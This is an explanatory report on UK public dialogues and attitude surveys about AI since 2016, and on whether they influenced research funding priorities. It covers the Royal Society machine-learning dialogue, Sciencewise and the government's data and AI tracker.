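# UK public dialogues on AI since 2016 and whether they reached research priorities

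## How public dialogue works in the UK, and how to tell whether it affects research

In a public dialogue, members of the public learn about a subject from specialists, discuss it at length with the help of facilitators, and give their considered views to the body that commissioned the dialogue. British research funders have experimented with the method since the 1990s, first on plant biotechnology and later on stem cells, nanotechnology and geoengineering. Since 2016 there have also been dialogues on AI. The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, held one on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data), the government's Sciencewise programme supported one on AI in policing, and a People's Panel on AI met around the AI Safety Summit of 2023.

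A dialogue can lead a regulator to tighten the rules for a technology without changing what universities and companies research. Research priorities are the subjects, budgets and selection criteria that funders and laboratories use to decide what research gets done. They also include funders' calls, which are published invitations to apply for money on a set topic. Evidence that a dialogue influenced any of these is much scarcer than evidence that someone read its report.

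### Surveys, workshops and mini-publics

A survey puts fixed questions to a large sample that matches the population. Respondents get little or no briefing, so their answers show what people currently think, including those who have never thought about the subject before. For *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) surveyed 8,000 UK adults and held eight focus groups and more than 20 interviews. CaSE found that 66% supported more public involvement in deciding what kinds of research and development get funded at UK level, and 68% at regional level. These figures don't show what those people would fund, or whether they would still want a say after a day learning how funding works.

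A tracker survey repeats the same questions at intervals to show how opinion changes, which works only if the method stays the same. According to the Science Museum Group's *Britain's science paradox*, the 2025 round of the government's Public Attitudes to Science survey reached 5,281 adults, mostly online, whereas earlier rounds had relied on face-to-face interviews. People may answer differently online than in person, which could explain some of the apparent change since the last round.

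Workshops involve fewer people but give them more time to discuss the subject. In *Public Dialogue Review* (2012), Robert Doubleday and Rachel Teubner of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy examined the research councils' dialogues and found much the same design throughout. Recruiters assemble about 20 people who broadly resemble the population of their area, and organisers repeat the workshop in several parts of the country. For a dialogue on geoengineering, recruiters balanced age, gender, social grade, ethnicity, work status and whether people had children. Researchers attend to explain their work and answer questions. Some dialogues bring participants back for another session after they have had time to think.

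A dialogue produces a written account of participants' arguments, sometimes with a ranking of options. In the synthetic biology dialogue, for instance, participants were much happier with energy uses that kept the engineered material contained than with uses that released it into the environment, because they worried about unintended consequences. That reason is more useful to a funder than a percentage for or against synthetic biology. But the workshops cannot show how many people nationally share the worry, and Doubleday and Teubner report that policymakers often doubt findings from such small groups and press for a survey as well.

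Their review also found a less familiar weakness, which is that participants kept giving the same answers on very different topics. They supported the research conditionally, and wanted a fair sharing of benefits and risks, a clear social need, value for money, and regulation that keeps pace. Doubleday and Teubner attribute this partly to how organisers frame the dialogues. Organisers describe a problem, present research that might address it, and ask people to weigh the pros and cons, so conditional support is a natural response. When a dialogue on AI also ends in conditional support, the format may explain that result as much as people's views on AI do.

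A mini-public is a small group, chosen to reflect the wider population, that hears and questions witnesses, deliberates and agrees on its own recommendations. Organisers often choose members by sortition, a lottery adjusted so that the group matches the population on age, sex, region and similar traits. Nanojury UK, a citizens' jury on nanotechnology, worked in roughly this way. It met in Halifax for eight evening sessions in 2005 and heard six witnesses from academic science, industry and campaign groups, according to *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an article by the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines.

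The recommendations show what a cross-section of people would advise after hearing those witnesses. Different witnesses might have led them to different recommendations, and a single panel cannot show whether they would have. Soft Machines also records, without endorsing it, the constitutional objection that the science minister is accountable for the science budget to Parliament, not to a handful of people in a citizens' jury.

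### Upstream engagement and its critics

Upstream engagement means involving the public before funders and scientists have settled the direction of research, rather than when a product is about to reach the market. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, popularised the phrase in Britain. The pamphlet appeared after damaging public rows over BSE ("mad cow disease") and genetically modified crops, when nanotechnology looked likely to cause another.

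James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis divided the history into phases. From the mid-1980s, scientists tried to improve the public's understanding of science, believing that people distrusted it because they knew too little, a theory critics called the deficit model. In 2000 a House of Lords committee called for dialogue, and consultations, focus groups and citizens' juries became more common. Wilsdon and Willis welcomed this but thought it insufficient, because organisers tended to ask narrow questions at particular stages of development. They wanted the public to be able to ask who would own a technology, who would benefit and what it was for. They wrote that the link from engagement back to the priorities and everyday practice of science remained "fuzzy and unclear". They credited much of the thinking to Brian Wynne and others at Lancaster University, and they already counted AI among the fields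 raising ethical and social dilemmas.

Upstream dialogue, held while the science is far from any application, may leave participants with nothing definite to form a view about. Soft Machines points out that the further a piece of science is from application, the harder it is to explain and the more experts disagree about where it will lead.

Ten years after the pamphlet, Wilsdon had become more guarded. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) accepted that advocates like themselves could be accused of over-promising. Their main criticism was that, after the workshop, an institution can use the dialogue to win trust for a course it has already chosen, which helps to close a debate the exercise was supposed to open. The small scale of these exercises makes this worse, because a few dozen people in a room look "microscopic" beside global science.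 All three were insiders who had run or evaluated such exercises, and Jack Stilgoe sat on the Sciencewise steering group. They had also seen institutions take the results seriously, and they did not want engagement abandoned.

Two of their remarks are important for AI. Social scientists and dialogue organisers had paid far more attention to genomics than to information technology, and engagement concentrated on universities and public bodies, although most innovation happens in private companies. A public funder that commissions a dialogue can change its own funding calls, but it has no comparable control over the research plans of a company building AI systems.

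### How Sciencewise works

To address the criticism that consultation can be empty, Sciencewise supports only dialogues that have a "policy hook", a clear link to a decision, and whose organisers know who will be listening to the outcome. This rule appears in Sciencewise's guiding principles, *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, whose latest government version is dated January 2018. Commissioners must be open to changing their minds, and the dialogue must start early enough to influence the decision.

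Under the principles, participants should also hear a range of perspectives, question the specialists, and learn at the start how far they can influence the result. Reports should set out disagreements and the reasons for them, and someone independent should evaluate the process. Sciencewise prefers to open with broad questions. Its example is asking how the country should meet its future energy needs before asking whether it should build nuclear power stations.

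Under the principles, dialogue only informs decisions, which ministers or officials make. Policymakers are responsible for explaining why they adopted or rejected the results. The document states that participants do not fully represent the public, but that their considered advice gives "strong indications" of how the public at large feels. Workshops of 20 people can support that claim about the kinds of concern the public has, but hardly at all about how widespread each concern is.

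The Sciencewise programme began in 2004 and is funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. A department or agency that wants a dialogue can get matched funding for up to 50% of the cost and a dedicated specialist adviser on dialogue methods, according to the programme's director (Weeks, 2026, *Sciencewise*). Involve, a public participation charity, has run the programme since 2012 and now leads a consortium with the British Science Association and the National Co-ordinating Centre for Public Engagement (Involve, *National government*).

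Katie Weeks's favourite example is mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique that uses genetic material from three people to prevent a mother from passing on mitochondrial disease. When researchers in Newcastle developed it, newspapers ran worried stories about "three-parent" babies. In 2012 the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, commissioned a Sciencewise dialogue that involved more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other stakeholders. The technique became legal in 2015, and in the summer of 2025 the press reported the birth of eight healthy babies with little fuss.

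Weeks argues that the dialogue made the technique more acceptable by revealing ethical concerns that regulators could then address. The route from dialogue to regulation is fairly clear. The dialogue's effect on acceptance is harder to establish, because Weeks runs the programme and three years of other argument separated the dialogue from the law. The decision was also about whether, and on what terms, to allow a treatment that scientists had already developed. A dialogue can therefore meet the policy-hook rule in full without addressing what research to fund.

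UKRI later commissioned a review of the programme from the School of International Futures (SOIF), a foresight organisation. SOIF's *From dialogue to experience* credits Sciencewise with more than 60 dialogues. UKRI says the 2020 Sciencewise Review offered recommendations for future models of the programme but doesn't list them, so it is difficult to say which later changes came from it.

*Priorities for public insight in research and innovation policy*, the 2024 plan of the research funder UKRI, describes a shift over the previous two years towards dialogues led by UKRI's own teams and towards public input into the choice of research. Because UKRI also awards grants, findings from the dialogues it commissions can reach funding decisions more directly. The plan also mentions work with Responsible AI UK, a UKRI research programme, and names AI and the future of work as a subject on which public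 views are needed.

A new evaluation began in autumn 2025. Anna Beckett, an independent evaluator, circulated a 14-question survey for Sciencewise about the programme's impact so far and what should come next. Responses were due by 14 November, and no results appear to be public as of December 2026.

### Three questions for each dialogue

The cases that follow differ in size, sponsor and method, so the same three questions go to each of them:

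- Were participants asked about the direction of research?
- Did the commissioning body turn their views into a recommendation about research?
- Did a funder or laboratory then change a call, a budget or a selection criterion because of it?

This is a stricter test than evaluators usually apply. Doubleday and Teubner found that all six of the research council dialogues they studied closely had some impact, but they counted contributions to a council's general strategy. They found that only two of the six had an impact on a specific funding call, and a third on a research programme. Wherever a dialogue had a positive effect, the decision-makers had been involved in it in some way. The methods used in the dialogue sessions did not explain the differences in impact.

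At least one British dialogue meets all three criteria. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), now part of UKRI, planned to spend £15 million on nanotechnology for healthcare and needed to choose which areas to focus on. Academics, doctors and companies helped it draw up six options. Contractors then held two workshops in each of four cities (London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea), with 22 members of the public in each workshop and council staff present. Participants ranked early diagnosis first and better-targeted drug delivery second, according to Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008). They had most misgivings about "theranostics", devices that would diagnose a condition and release the treatment automatically, because these seemed to take control away from the patient. The council's expert advisers recommended the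 two areas that participants had ranked highest, and the council called for research proposals in those areas.

The "because" in the third question is always hard to establish, since experts might have made the same choice without the dialogue. Here there is some evidence that they would not have. *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn, 2008) quotes Jones, who advised EPSRC on nanotechnology, as saying that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics. It also reports that he knew of no other public consultation that had tangibly determined funding. Jones sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he was not a neutral witness. EPSRC was more careful in a letter to Times Higher Education, saying that the dialogue had contributed to the choice alongside expert advice, for that one call, and that it still accepted proposals across the whole of nanotechnology.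 The public had therefore redirected £15 million without shutting down a field. It had also chosen from options that specialists wrote, which is probably why the results were specific enough to use.

A recent dialogue on ultra-processed food shows how a case can stall at the last question. UKRI and Sciencewise commissioned it in December 2024 with support from the Food Standards Agency (UKRI, *Making Sense of UPFs*, 2026). Its stated purpose was to bring public views into research priorities at an early stage (UKRI, *Making sense of ultra-processed foods*), and the report groups participants' research recommendations under three themes. The 132 participants spent more than 20 hours on the subject. They wanted evidence on risks to children, on additives and on the wider food system, and many thought researchers should first agree on a definition.

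UKRI says in *Families ‘left in dark’ on UPFs risks to children* that it is already acting on these insights through a new £3 million programme on diet and health, run jointly with the environment department. But the programme aims to turn bioscience into healthier and more sustainable food products faster, which is quite different from what the participants asked for. UKRI has not shown that they changed any part of it. The sum is also tiny for a funder that invests £8 billion a year, the figure given in RSA's *Rethinking Public Dialogue* (2025). The dialogue was well run and produced research recommendations, but so far only UKRI's own statement links them to funding. UKRI may yet issue a call that follows them more closely.

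## The Royal Society and Ipsos MORI dialogue on machine learning

In November 2015 the Royal Society started a policy project on machine learning, focusing on uses that already existed or were likely within five to ten years. Hardly anyone had studied what the British public thought of the subject, so the Society commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out. Ipsos MORI used a survey, workshops, discussion groups and an online community, and reported the results in *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017).

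### The survey, the workshops and the online community

Between 22 January and 8 February 2016, interviewers visited 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain. Only 9% had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew at least a fair amount about it. But 89% had heard of at least one of the eight applications the interviewers described. The best known was computers that recognise speech and answer questions (76%), and the least known was computers that invest in the stock market (30%).

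Interviewers then read out one argument for machine learning and one about its dangers, and asked how the benefits and risks compared. In response, 29% said the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% said the risks outweighed the benefits, 36% thought the two were equal, and 7% didn't know. Since nine in ten had not heard the term before the interview, the even split may reflect the balanced introduction as much as any settled opinion.

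Opinion was much less evenly divided on particular uses. For facial recognition that picks out criminals on CCTV, 61% thought the benefits were greater than the risks and 15% thought the risks were greater. The figures were 27% and 45% for driverless vehicles, and 22% and 48% for military robots that make their own decisions.

The workshops took place in March 2016. Ipsos MORI recruited people in the street, with quotas to ensure a range of ages, ethnic groups and social backgrounds. In London and Birmingham, the same participants met on a Friday evening and again all day on Saturday. The Oxford and Huddersfield groups each met for a single evening. In Oxford, recruiters sought people who were at ease with technology, and in Huddersfield, people who relied heavily on services such as the NHS and employment support. The appendix lists 73 participants: 28 in London, 27 in Birmingham, 10 in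 Oxford and eight in Huddersfield.

Facilitators gave them eight case studies, which only partly matched the survey's eight applications:

- health (cancer screening, and detecting Parkinson's disease or mental illness from a person's voice)
- social care (robots that help older people at home)
- marketing (tailored adverts)
- transport (driverless vehicles)
- finance (spotting fraud, and warning customers whose balance is low)
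- crime (predicting patterns so that police can decide where to send officers)
- education (online courses that adapt to the learner)
- art (poems written by a computer)

Later, 244 people signed up to an online community with five weeks of activities spread over three months. Most came through a specialist online recruitment company and had taken part in other studies, so they were probably more engaged than the average person. They discussed their worries about machine learning in more detail and tested draft animations and infographics for the Royal Society, so the online community helped the Society explain machine learning to the public as well as learn what the public thought.

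### How participants judged machine learning

Workshop participants had no single view of the technology. They assessed each application separately, and Ipsos MORI identified five overlapping criteria in their discussions.

Participants wanted to know the intentions of whoever was developing or using the system. They also asked who would benefit, and were less enthusiastic about applications that seemed to serve only private profit. They asked whether machine learning was necessary, especially where people already did the job well. In the poetry case study, facilitators showed a video with one poem by Gertrude Stein and one by an algorithm, and most participants believed that a human had written the algorithm's poem. They still saw little value in using machine learning to write poetry, because people have been writing it for centuries.

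Participants also often thought machine learning was inappropriate if it would remove valuable human contact. Finally, they asked whether the machine would make a decision by itself, and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be. In a small experiment within the survey, interviewers asked half the sample to imagine that an investment company's computer would invest their retirement savings automatically, and 24% said they would be comfortable with this. The other half were told that a human adviser had to authorise the investment, and 34% said they would be comfortable.

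Medical diagnosis did best on these criteria. Participants could see who would benefit, understood that the technique already worked, and expected experienced doctors to check the results. They thought driverless cars carried the greatest risk to society.

Their worries about machine learning in general fell into four groups:

- **Harm.** A driverless car might crash, or a system might misdiagnose a patient.
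- **Replacement.** Machines might take people's jobs, or people might lose skills such as map reading by relying on machines.
- **Depersonalisation.** Services might lose human contact and empathy, and people might lose activities they valued, such as driving.
- **Restricted choice.** A system might put people in the wrong category and limit their options, for instance by steering a child towards a career too early.

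The case studies did not mention job losses, and Ipsos MORI had not planned to cover employment in detail. Participants still brought up the subject repeatedly, and some talked about their own jobs. They feared that machine learning could cause unemployment across the whole economy because it had many more uses than the automation that had replaced workers in car factories.

### What participants said about research

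Nobody asked the participants which research should come first. In the nearest survey question, on the role of government, 34% of respondents wanted the government to fund further research on machine learning, 37% preferred to leave development to the private sector with rules, and 12% wanted private development without rules. Another 8% wanted the government to act against the technology, for example with laws to discourage research. Respondents had to pick one statement, and none combined public funding with regulation, so the results don't show how many people wanted both. Ipsos MORI compared the 34% with the 79% who supported government funding of science in general, but warned that people are unlikely to favour spending on something they know little about.

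Workshop participants did discuss who should do the research. They expected universities to work out the principles with public money and companies to develop the products. Some resented this arrangement. One person in Birmingham complained that companies take what universities develop, "adjust it and sell it back to us".

The clearest opinion on spending came from the online community. When members discussed how useful each application was, some objected to driverless cars because they thought the money would do more good in healthcare or education. Their objection was about priorities between whole areas of public spending more than about which research projects to fund.

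### From four concerns to seven research areas

The Society published its own conclusions in April 2017. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) recommends that funding bodies support research in seven areas, though not to the exclusion of others, because progress in them would affect how acceptable the technology was to the public:

- **Interpretability:** giving people an explanation they can understand of how a system works or why it produced a result.
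- **Robustness:** checking that a system performs reliably, including in conditions unlike those in its training data.
- **Privacy:** using sensitive data without exposing the people it describes.
- **Fairness:** coping with flawed real-world data and preventing discrimination.
- **Causality:** finding causes in data as well as correlations.
- **Human-machine interaction:** designing systems that people can work with safely and effectively.
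- **Security:** protecting systems from attack and keeping them under the control of their rightful users.

The Society did not match the four public concerns to these areas one by one, so the comparison below is an interpretation based on how the two reports describe the concerns and the research.

| Participants' concern | Closest research areas | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Robustness, security | Close for robustness. Security research mainly deals with attackers, while participants mostly feared accidents and errors. |
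| Replacement | None | Human-machine interaction covers how people and systems work together, but not who loses a job. |
| Depersonalisation | Human-machine interaction | Partial. The research could improve a system's responses to people, but participants wanted human staff to stay. |
| Restricted choice | Fairness, interpretability, causality | Good for stereotyping and unexplained refusals, weaker for the belief that individuals are unpredictable. |

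Participants' concerns best match the Royal Society's on robustness. Participants wanted driverless cars to pass tests on icy roads, in heavy rain and with objects suddenly appearing in front of them. The Royal Society described the same problem in technical terms, noting that a system may perform well on its test data and then encounter something in the real world that the data didn't cover.

The Society's research priorities match participants' concern about depersonalisation less closely. Participants were happy for a robot to lift a patient if this gave the human carer more time to talk. The work that the Society grouped under human-machine interaction included systems that try to read a person's emotions and respond to them. A care provider could use such systems to support its staff or, as participants feared, to employ fewer of them. The Society worried instead that these systems might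 gain undesirable influence over people.

Fairness research addresses part of the concern about restricted choice. The Society wanted methods for building algorithms whose conclusions could be shown not to correlate with characteristics such as ethnicity. Some participants objected more fundamentally that data about similar people can never capture an individual. Fairness methods don't resolve this objection, because an algorithm could treat every ethnic group equally and still be wrong about a particular person.

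Privacy is missing from the table because it was not one of the four concerns, but participants kept returning to it even though the workshops did not focus on it. They worried, for example, that supermarkets would sell shopping data to insurers. The four headings therefore understate how much of the list reflected what people had said.

The concern about replacement led to a recommendation that society give "urgent consideration" to how everyone can share in the benefits of machine learning, but it did not become one of the seven research areas. Unlike the recommendation on those areas, which is addressed to funding bodies that could act on it, this recommendation is addressed to nobody in particular. It also proposes no research on employment, although the Society promised to keep exploring the subject.

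### Why interpretability came first

Interpretability comes first in the list, although the Society did not say the list was ranked. Its position is surprising because most participants showed little interest in how algorithms work. They were content to know that a system learns from data and makes predictions, and they assumed that nobody would keep using one that didn't work.

People can want a decision explained without caring how a neural network operates. The Oxford group accepted that an algorithm might assess mortgage applications, but wanted it to tell rejected applicants which criteria they had failed to meet. A group in Birmingham feared that if nobody could trace how a system had reached its decisions, an error might go unnoticed and keep affecting people unfairly.

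The Royal Society made its own case for interpretability mostly on technical and legal grounds. It argued that people who understand a system can better predict how it will behave in untested situations and find its faults. The Society's main example was a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of complications or death. The model rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk than doctors would have expected. These patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively, and a hospital that trusted the model without examining it might have given them less treatment. The Society also pointed to the EU's data protection law, which was due to give people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions.

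The dialogue therefore supports research that would give people usable explanations of decisions made about them. It offers much less support for studying the inner workings of models when that work isn't expected to produce such explanations.

### Did the dialogue set the list?

Experts had probably already identified most of the concerns on the list. The Royal Society said researchers were already working on each of the four concerns it described. Its references on fairness and interpretability include work by Zemel and colleagues from 2013 and by Caruana and colleagues from 2015, both published before the workshops. The report's working group included several machine learning researchers, among them Zoubin Ghahramani and Neil Lawrence, as well as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

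Two members of the group presented the dialogue to other researchers in 2016, at a lunchtime session of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Sabine Hauert spoke about what the public thought, and Ghahramani about how research could help with concerns such as transparency. The abstract for the session, the Royal Society's *People and machines*, mentions privacy, stereotyping, interpretability, robustness and human-machine interaction, and describes many of these as active areas of research. These topics cover most of the final list, and the abstract predates the report by months. However, the session took place after the workshops, so participants could already have influenced the selection.

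The Society's omissions also suggest that experts shaped the list. The Society turned concerns that machine learning researchers could work on into research areas, but it left out the fear of losing jobs, even though participants had raised it without prompting and economists could have studied it.

Participants had ranked applications, and a research agenda built on their rankings would have been different, favouring medical diagnosis over driverless cars and computer-written poetry. When the Society did recommend public money for particular sectors, through the government's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, it gave manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, law, energy, cities and transport as examples. Its reason was that industry's use of machine learning was patchy. By contrast, participants in the 2008 nanomedicine dialogue ranked the actual funding options.

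The dialogue may still have affected which topics the Society chose. The report lists other challenges, such as learning from less labelled data and building better hardware, but treats them as largely technical and leaves them out of the seven. The dialogue gave the Society a public reason to ask for money for fairness or robustness in particular. Only a draft list from before March 2016 would show whether the working group would have chosen the same seven without the dialogue.

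Two other recommendations follow more directly from the dialogue. The Society wanted large machine learning programmes to fund researchers' engagement with the public, and postgraduates in the field to be trained in ethics. Both would change how researchers work and what grants pay for, but not which questions researchers study.

### What funders did next

The Royal Society could recommend research areas, but most of the public money would have to come from others, chiefly UKRI, which the government was still setting up in 2017. UKRI has since funded a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems and another called Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) describes projects on auditing AI for harm with public participation, AI in law enforcement, and the limits of large language models in medicine.

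These subjects overlap with the seven areas, and policing and health were both case studies in 2016. But the overlap is weak evidence of influence, because by then researchers in many countries were working on fair and trustworthy AI for their own reasons. It is unclear whether any UKRI or EPSRC call or strategy cites the Royal Society dialogue. Without such a document, nobody can say whether the dialogue changed what these bodies funded.

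By August 2025, RAi UK's researchers had recorded 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy, but none of the headline categories covers changes the public made to a research project.

RAi UK also has a working group on public participation, chaired by Jack Stilgoe, a co-author of the 2014 critique of public engagement. Its members include specialists from Sciencewise, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI. According to RAi UK, the group will decide which AI topics most need public dialogue, commission small research initiatives and plan a more ambitious one. It wants public values to be central to research on responsible AI. But when it argues for involving people early, it means early in policymaking, and its published description does not mention the 2016 dialogue.

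RAi UK and EPSRC also funded Public Voices in AI, a year-long project to bring public views into AI research, development and policy. As part of it, *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reported for the Ada Lovelace Institute on deliberations with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. Researchers from each community helped run the deliberations, partly to reach people whom AI research often overlooks. The study looked for ways in which the assumptions behind UK AI policy and research differ from what people expect.

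The main difference was over what AI is for. Participants accepted that AI mattered to the economy, but they saw economic growth as only one part of the public good. They doubted that a programme would serve the public good if it began by looking for AI solutions to social problems. They also wanted communities to have more control over how AI enters their lives.

The institute's researchers drew up four expectations from these discussions and developed them with participants in a final workshop. The expectations were that AI should be equitable and support people's abilities, care for human and community needs, take account of future generations, and be used only where it is necessary and effective. Two of the 2016 criteria, necessity and human contact, reappear here in a different form. Whether or not these views are common, participants questioned whether AI was the right response to a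 problem at all, which research on making systems fairer or more robust does not address.

O'Keeffe also noticed a change in how the authorities talk about involving the public. In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended more public dialogue on AI. By 2024 the phrase "public dialogue" and the emphasis on public engagement had disappeared from official statements on AI policy.

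## Government surveys and workshops on AI

The Royal Society's 2016 survey measured attitudes at a single point in time. In late 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit for trustworthy uses of data and AI, began a repeated survey called the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker. CDEI later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The tracker has had four rounds, and DSIT published the latest results in December 2024. Government bodies also commissioned workshops on AI governance, the models behind chatbots, policing and skills.

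### How the tracker works

The research company Savanta interviews between 4,200 and 5,000 adults online in each wave. It recruits them through Cint, a supplier of survey respondents, and sets quotas so that the sample resembles the UK adult population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade.

Savanta then corrects any remaining imbalance by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. For the fourth wave, reported in DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), it interviewed extra people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland so that DSIT could report their views separately. Northern Ireland has only 3% of UK adults but supplied 530 of the 4,947 respondents, or 11%, so Savanta counted those 530 people as if they were 137 in the UK totals. Weighting can only correct for characteristics that Savanta measured. If people who answer online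 surveys are keener on technology than their neighbours of the same age and class, the results will still be too favourable to AI.

An online survey also misses people who are rarely online, so Savanta telephones about 200 of them in each wave. To qualify, they must agree with at least three of five statements, such as that they find smartphones difficult or don't tend to use email. Not doing the activity counts as agreeing. DSIT reports their answers separately and advises caution in comparing them with the online results, because the interview method is different.

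The telephone results are also hard to compare over time. Savanta used no quotas or weights in the first wave, and the group it reached was entirely white, with an average age of 71. It introduced weighting in the second wave, and CDEI warned readers not to compare the two waves. In 2024, only 77 people in the telephone group answered the question about AI's effect on society. Even if Savanta had picked them at random, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

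### Which changes in opinion are real

The table tracks six questions across the online samples. The first-wave figures come from CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), the second-wave figures from CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), the third-wave figures from CDEI's report of the same name on that wave, and the fourth-wave figures from DSIT's report.

| Share of respondents who | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Comparable? |
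|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% | 96% | Yes |
| say they can at least partly explain AI | 63% | 56% | 66% | 71% | Yes |
| expect AI to be good for healthcare | not asked | 57% | 51% | 52% | Yes |
| expect AI to be bad for job opportunities for people like them | not asked | 34% | 43% | 40% | Yes |
| expect AI to be good for crime prevention | not asked | not asked | 44% | 49% | No, the wording changed |
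| expect AI to be good for society | not asked | 16% | 14% | 43% | Not in 2024, when the scoring changed |

The clearest change is that people became less confident about jobs between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 33% expected AI to improve job opportunities for people like them and 34% expected it to harm them. A year later the figures were 22% and 43%. In between, chatbots based on large language models had come into wide use. The survey results don't establish that chatbots caused the change, but other answers moved in the same direction. The share expecting AI to make everyday tasks easier fell from 59% to 52%, and the share expecting it to make society fairer fell from 29% to 22%. The later dip in pessimism about jobs, from 43% to 40%, is too small to mean much.

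The most dramatic change in the table, the rise in positive views from 14% to 43%, is an artefact of how scores were grouped. Savanta asked people to rate AI's likely effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). CDEI counted only scores of 8–10 as positive in 2022 and 2023, but DSIT counted 6–10 in 2024 and explained the change in a footnote. The negative group also widened, from 0–3 to 0–4, so its rise from 25% to 33% is no more reliable.

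The telephone group's results suggest how much the new scoring matters. CDEI's 2023 report put 68% of the group's 2022 answers in the neutral band and 3% in the negative band, which leaves at most 29% positive. DSIT's 2024 report gives the positive share for the same year as 64%. Both figures can be right only if DSIT rescored the old answers, in which case the new bands alone more than doubled the share counted as positive. DSIT's report doesn't give a rescored figure for the online sample, so readers can't tell from it whether people became more hopeful about AI's effect on society in 2024.

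Answers to another question suggest that people didn't become much more comfortable with AI. Savanta asked those who had heard of AI for one word that best described how they felt about it. "Scary" made up about 9% of usable answers in 2022 (292 of 3,132) and about 14% in 2024 (444 of 3,225). "Robot" became less than half as common over the same period, which DSIT thinks may mean that people now have a more realistic idea of AI.

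In its 2022 report, CDEI wrote that 46% of respondents could give at least a partial explanation of AI, down from 50% in 2021. Those figures seem to leave out the people who said they could explain it in detail (10% in 2022 and 13% in 2021). Adding them gives 56% and 63%, which agree with CDEI's other reports.

The seven-point fall in understanding of AI in the six months to mid-2022 may reflect differences between two online samples, since it is hard to see why people would have come to understand AI less. The later increase is 15 points from 2022 but only eight from 2021. Differences between samples are less likely to explain the gloomier answers of 2023. In 2022, people who could explain AI were more hopeful about healthcare than those who couldn't. The 2023 sample claimed to understand AI better, so it should have been more hopeful about healthcare, but it was less hopeful.

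Some real changes may have little to do with data or AI. Trust in the government to act in people's best interest rose from 31% to 38% between 2023 and 2024, and trust in how it handles data rose too. But Savanta did the 2024 interviews in July and August, just after a general election had brought a different party to power, so respondents were judging a different government than in 2023.

DSIT also draws too strong a conclusion from one set of answers. Respondents chose up to three areas where the government should manage AI carefully, and healthcare, policing and social care all received fewer votes than in 2022. DSIT suggests that confidence in the governance of AI in public services may be growing. But with only three choices each, people who became more worried about banks would have had to drop another area. DSIT also added the tax system to the list in 2024, so respondents had one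 more area to choose from.

### Questions about uses and risks, but not research

None of the questions in the four reports asks what AI research the government should fund or what laboratories should study. The nearest is a question about risks, from which a funder might try to infer research priorities. In 2023 Savanta asked people to choose up to three of the greatest risks from AI:

- people losing their jobs (45%)
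- people losing creativity and problem-solving skills (35%)
- humans losing control of AI (34%)
- AI being used for cybercrime and terrorism (23%)
- AI making decisions that humans can't understand or explain (23%)
- AI being biased and producing unfair outcomes (14%)

The Royal Society's seven research areas include interpretability and fairness, which correspond to the last two risks in the ranking, but not job losses, the public's biggest concern. However, people can fear losing their jobs without thinking that more research would help, and they may rate bias as a smaller danger but still think it worth researching. News coverage probably influenced the ranking. CDEI thought the high figure for loss of control reflected the attention existential risks had received in the months before the interviews.

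Each wave also included an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary scenarios. Researchers varied the details at random to work out which ones influenced people's choices. In 2023 each scenario combined a use of AI with a benefit and a risk. The use accounted for about 61% of people's choices, the risk for 24% and the benefit for 15%. People most favoured AI that detects cancer in X-ray images, and they disliked AI that marks homework or predicts who will fail to repay a loan. Workshop participants in 2016 had also judged each use of machine learning separately.

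Respondents in the experiment had to pick one scenario from each pair, and every scenario carried some risk. They were slightly more likely to choose a scenario whose stated risk was that nobody could easily understand how the technology makes decisions. This means only that opacity put them off less than the alternatives, which included the theft of personal information, so it is weak evidence about how much the public values research on interpretability.

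The experiments can't show trends, because CDEI and DSIT redesigned them for every wave. The other three experiments were about sharing data. The 2022 survey also asked what would make people more comfortable sharing personal details to help check algorithms for unfairness. A panel of independent experts reviewing each request would reassure 54%, and a panel of ordinary citizens 40%. CDEI concluded from the survey that people prefer to leave decisions about managing data to experts.

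CDEI's result is compatible with CaSE's finding that most UK adults want more public involvement in research funding. A person may want a trained official to handle their ethnicity data and still want a say in how the government spends research money. CDEI's result therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the public would rather leave research priorities to scientists.

Savanta also found that in 2024, 76% of online respondents trusted academic researchers to act in their best interest, compared with 42% of the telephone group. These figures don't measure what people want those researchers to work on.

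### What the tracker was meant to inform

In *The tide is changing* (2023), its announcement of the third wave, CDEI said that the survey "informs the government's approach to future policy development". The reports are sometimes more specific. In 2022 CDEI said that the findings on personal details would inform its work helping organisations check their products for algorithmic bias. In 2024 the minister for AI, Feryal Clark, presented the findings as a way to keep new projects such as the National Data Library in line with public values. Both purposes concern how organisations use data and AI, and neither involves a research call or budget.

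The best-documented influence in these reports is on the survey itself. In 2023 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, recommended expanding surveys like the tracker to cover the linking of data between organisations. DSIT responded by making data sharing the subject of the 2024 experiment. The reports show no similar link between the public's answers and research funding.

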